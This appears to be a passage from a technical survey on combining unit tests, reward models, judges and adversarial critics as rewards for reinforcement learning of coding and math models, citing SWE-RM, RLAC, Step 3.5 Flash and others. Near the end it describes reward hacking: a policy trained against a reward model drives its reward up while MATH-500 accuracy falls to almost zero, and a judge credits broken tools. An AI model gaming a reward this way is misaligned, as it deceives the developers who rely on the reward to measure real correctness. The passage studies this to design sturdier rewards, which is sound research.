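The final reward model, also called SWE-RM, reads the full record of an agent's work and its patch, then answers yes or no to whether the patch resolves the issue. Its score s is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The hybrid reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1+s & \text{if the tests pass}\\ s & \text{if the agent finishes but the tests fail}\\ s-0.5 & \text{if the agent does not finish}\end{cases}$$

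A pass earns at least 1 and a failure at most 1, so no failure can outrank a pass. Apart from the penalty for unfinished work, the combined reward is a weighted sum with w at 0.5, multiplied by two. An unfinished attempt can still outrank a finished failure. If the reward model scores the unfinished attempt 0.9, it earns 0.4 after the penalty, more than a finished failure with a score of 0.3.

When every attempt in a group fails, the reward model provides almost all of the training signal, and even small differences in its scores can have a large effect. Shum and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per problem and calculated advantages as GRPO does. If all 16 attempts finish and fail, and the reward model scores 15 of them 0.10 and the other 0.11, the higher-scoring attempt gets an advantage of +3.87. Tests would give the same advantage to the only correct attempt in a group of 16. HERO's bands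 have the same effect however narrow they are, because dividing by the spread of the group's scores enlarges small differences.

Ranking failed attempts can be useful if a higher score means that an attempt is closer to a working repair. The AUC can't show whether it does, because it doesn't compare failed attempts with each other. Shum and colleagues removed problems that were too difficult for the policy, which reduced the number of groups in which every attempt failed.

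The policy trained with the hybrid reward solved 54.8% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the one trained with tests alone. The policy trained with SWE-RM's score alone improved quickly at first but ended up weaker than the hybrid one. The table shows the share of tasks solved on four other benchmarks. The last row is for a policy trained with a less accurate, poorly calibrated reward model.

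| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The hybrid's three-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is only 15 tasks, so chance could have affected it, but the hybrid also led on the other four benchmarks. Part of the gain may come from the penalty for unfinished work, which a plain pass/fail reward lacks.

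SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone on these four benchmarks, but it had learned from about 100,000 attempts that its developers labeled by running tests. Its scores generalize from those test results, so the comparison doesn't show that a judge can fully replace tests. SWE-RM may also be less affected by faults in individual test suites, as DeepSeek argued for the reward model in DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Shum and colleagues also removed tasks that no attempt had solved, since unfair tests were a likely reason.

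Training a reward model to predict test results took a lot of data. A model trained on 500 examples had an expected calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of a model trained on 100,000. The poorly calibrated model in the table was trained on 5,000. A developer can therefore run fewer tests during reinforcement learning, but only after running many to train the reward model.

### When a broken program still earns credit

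Some failures make a response useless, and a weighted sum can reward those too. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B to write small tools for language models. Each tool consists of a Python function and a schema, a short description that tells a model how to call the function. In an early version, the reward was

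$$R = f + e + 0.5\,j$$

Here f measures whether the schema's names match the code, e is the share of test questions a model answers correctly with the tool, and j is the score from a Qwen3-30B judge.

If the schema names a function that the code doesn't contain, no model can call the tool, so f and e are both 0. But the judge only halved its score for this fault, so a tool whose halved score was 0.4 would still get a reward of 0.2. Tam and colleagues call this a "gradient leak". In GRPO, it does the most harm when nearly every tool in the group is broken, because 0.2 can then be above the group's average and the update can make the broken tool more likely. If the other tools get 1 or more, the update still makes the broken one less likely.

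The training run collapsed. Over the first five steps, the share of tools that failed the structural check fell from 34.9% to 2.6%. It then jumped to 23.9% and 28.6% in the next two steps, and the average of e fell from 0.66 to 0.33.

The leak may not have caused this. Tam and colleagues say the training code stopped most broken attempts before the judge scored them. Their alternative explanation is that programs divided into several helper functions had tended to earn high rewards, so the policy wrote more of them, until none of the functions matched the name in the schema.

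They mainly recommend giving no judge credit to a response that fails the check, or using the judge only to break ties among responses that pass. They also advise tracking each kind of failure separately. At step 5 the average rewards looked healthy, but one step later nearly a quarter of the tools failed the structural check.

The final system still uses a judge, but passes its score to the training algorithm as a separate reward. On kinds of problems that the policy had not trained on, accuracy was 78.3% with the judge and 67.8% without it. These problems have exact answers, so the gain is in correctness and not just in another model's scores. On a set of image questions, the judge made no difference.

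### A critic that proposes the test

A model can also influence the reward without giving a score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a critic that reads a program and proposes one input likely to break it. A validator runs the program and a reference solution on that input. If the outputs match, the policy gets 1 and the critic 0. If they differ, the rewards are reversed. The policy π and the critic κ therefore have opposite goals:

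$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\kappa}\; \mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim\pi(x),\;t\sim\kappa(x,y)}\big[R(x,y,t)\big]$$

where x is the task, y the program and t the proposed test. A perfect critic would find a failing input whenever one existed, so a single test would reveal as much as running every possible test.

Given Program A, a good critic would propose the list [1, 2, 3, 4]. The reference solution returns 2.5 and Program A returns 3, so Program A gets 0. If the critic proposed [7] instead, Program A would pass and get an undeserved 1. A weak critic can cause false positives, but it can't make a correct program fail on a valid input if the reference solution is right.

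*RLAC*'s coding experiment did not fully meet that condition. The training set had no reference solutions, so the researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to generate them and kept those that did well on the existing tests. If those tests missed a bug, a flawed program could become a reference solution.

The table shows averages over several coding benchmarks for two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

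| Training | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 55.1% |
| Reward model | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| All existing tests | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| Critic and validator | 53.2% | 56.6% |

The critic's lead over the existing tests is less than 1 point in both columns, so the stronger argument for this method is efficiency. Training with the critic took 192,000 test runs, compared with about 7.86 million with the existing tests. Much of that reduction came from using 2,000 problems instead of roughly 22,000. Training with the critic also took fewer test runs per problem, about 96 instead of 357, but it required running and training a second model.

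The critic has to keep learning too. When Wu and colleagues froze it, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. The share stayed above 39% when the critic kept training. The final HumanEval scores differed by only two problems, with 92.1% for the frozen critic and 93.3% for the trained one.

A related experiment on short biographies shows how much the method depends on the validator. The critic flagged a claim as false, and the validator checked it against Wikipedia. Training raised the share of correct facts from 61.9% to 81.7%. With random verdicts in place of the validator's, the share after training was 60.7%.

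### Routing by task and by criterion

Many current pipelines avoid mixing the two signals on the same task. They use a checker wherever one works and a judge for everything else:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} c(x,y) & \text{if a checker covers task } x\\ j(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so a judge's high score for an essay is never compared with the score of a passing program. But every task updates the same policy, so a judge used only on essays can still make the policy worse at programming, as happened in DeepSeek-R1's run with a helpfulness reward model.

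DeepSeek-V4 follows this pattern. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a finer division:

| Task | Grader |
|---|---|
| Code, logic and instruction following | Rule-based checkers |
| Science and mathematics | A model that verifies the answer |
| General requests | A reward model that compares the response with a fixed reference response |
| Web searches | A language model that scores matching names and facts |
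| Research reports | A judge with a rubric |

StepFun chose a model to grade science and mathematics because it worked better than a matcher. Over 450 training steps on an internal model, scores averaged 2.0% higher with the model grader. Huang and colleagues found a similar gain in their main experiment.

In *Step 3.5 Flash*, a response to a judged task gets no reward if it contains invented citations, overconfident claims or text in the wrong language, and the reward model lowers its score for excessive length. For research reports, the judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied, but the training code converts these marks to yes or no. The developers found that the middle mark often disagreed with experts' preferences.

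StepFun also trained a second model to check the reward model's reasoning. If the reward model picked the better response for a bad reason, the second model reduced the reward model's training reward. Over 200 steps, policies trained with the improved reward model scored 0.5% to 3% higher on every benchmark. DeepSeekMath-V2's second judge served much the same purpose.

Routing can also work within a single response. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), each criterion on a rubric comes with either a reference answer or a scoring tool. With a reference answer, the judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1. With a tool, the judge only finds the relevant value in the response and passes it on, with instructions not to assess whether it is correct. The judge can still copy the wrong value, but the tool decides whether 0.333 is close enough to one third.

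### Does practice on checkable tasks make a better judge?

With routing, the judge is the only source of reward on tasks that no program can check. Some developers hope to make it more reliable on those tasks by training it on tasks that a program can check. Moonshot, another Chinese company, did this with Kimi K2 in 2025, using results from the policy's practice on checkable tasks to update the judge too. This should help the judge keep up with the policy, but it improves verdicts on uncheckable tasks only if the judge's skill transfers to them.

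In a modest form of transfer, a model predicts the result of a check on the same kind of task without running the check, as SWE-RM does. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains a critic of web pages this way. The critic sees only the requirements and the source code. During training, a browser runs each page to determine which requirements it meets, and the critic is rewarded for diagnosing this correctly. Later in training, it is also rewarded when its advice leads to a page that works better.

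Transfer to tasks with no checker is much harder to measure, because someone has to establish the right verdicts another way. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Tao and colleagues, who tested AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained on math answers that a program could check. They ran it on 750 responses to the HardVerify-Math problems and tried several score thresholds for acceptance.

| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
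|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |
| Best matcher | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |

Some of the reward model's skill carried over, since it accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones. But a good matcher was more accurate overall, even on these problems, which were chosen for being awkward to check. The problems also have known answers, though in unusual forms, so the result is weak evidence about grading an explanation or a software design, where there may be no single right answer.

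The reward model did worse once a policy trained against it. With the reward model as the only grader, a policy trained on problems that a matcher could check improved and then held steady at about 80% on MATH-500. When the training problems were ones the matcher could not check, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to almost zero.

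This suggests that the reward model was easier to exploit on problems unlike those it was trained on. However, the hard-to-check set may also contain problems that are harder to solve. Tao and colleagues built it from problems for which a model's answer had failed the matcher, and some of those answers may have failed because they were wrong.

Training may have taught Mahdavi and colleagues' proof judge mostly to recognize poor proof style. Similarly, a judge trained on unit tests could learn what failing programs tend to look like, which would be little help in grading an essay.

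The policy's skill may transfer more easily than the judge's. Tao and colleagues' Qwen policy averaged 66.3% on two sets of hard-to-check problems after training with bands on easily checked problems, and 56.5% after training on hard-to-check problems instead. In this case, training with a reliable check prepared the policy better than training with a less reliable one, even though the latter used problems more like those in the test.
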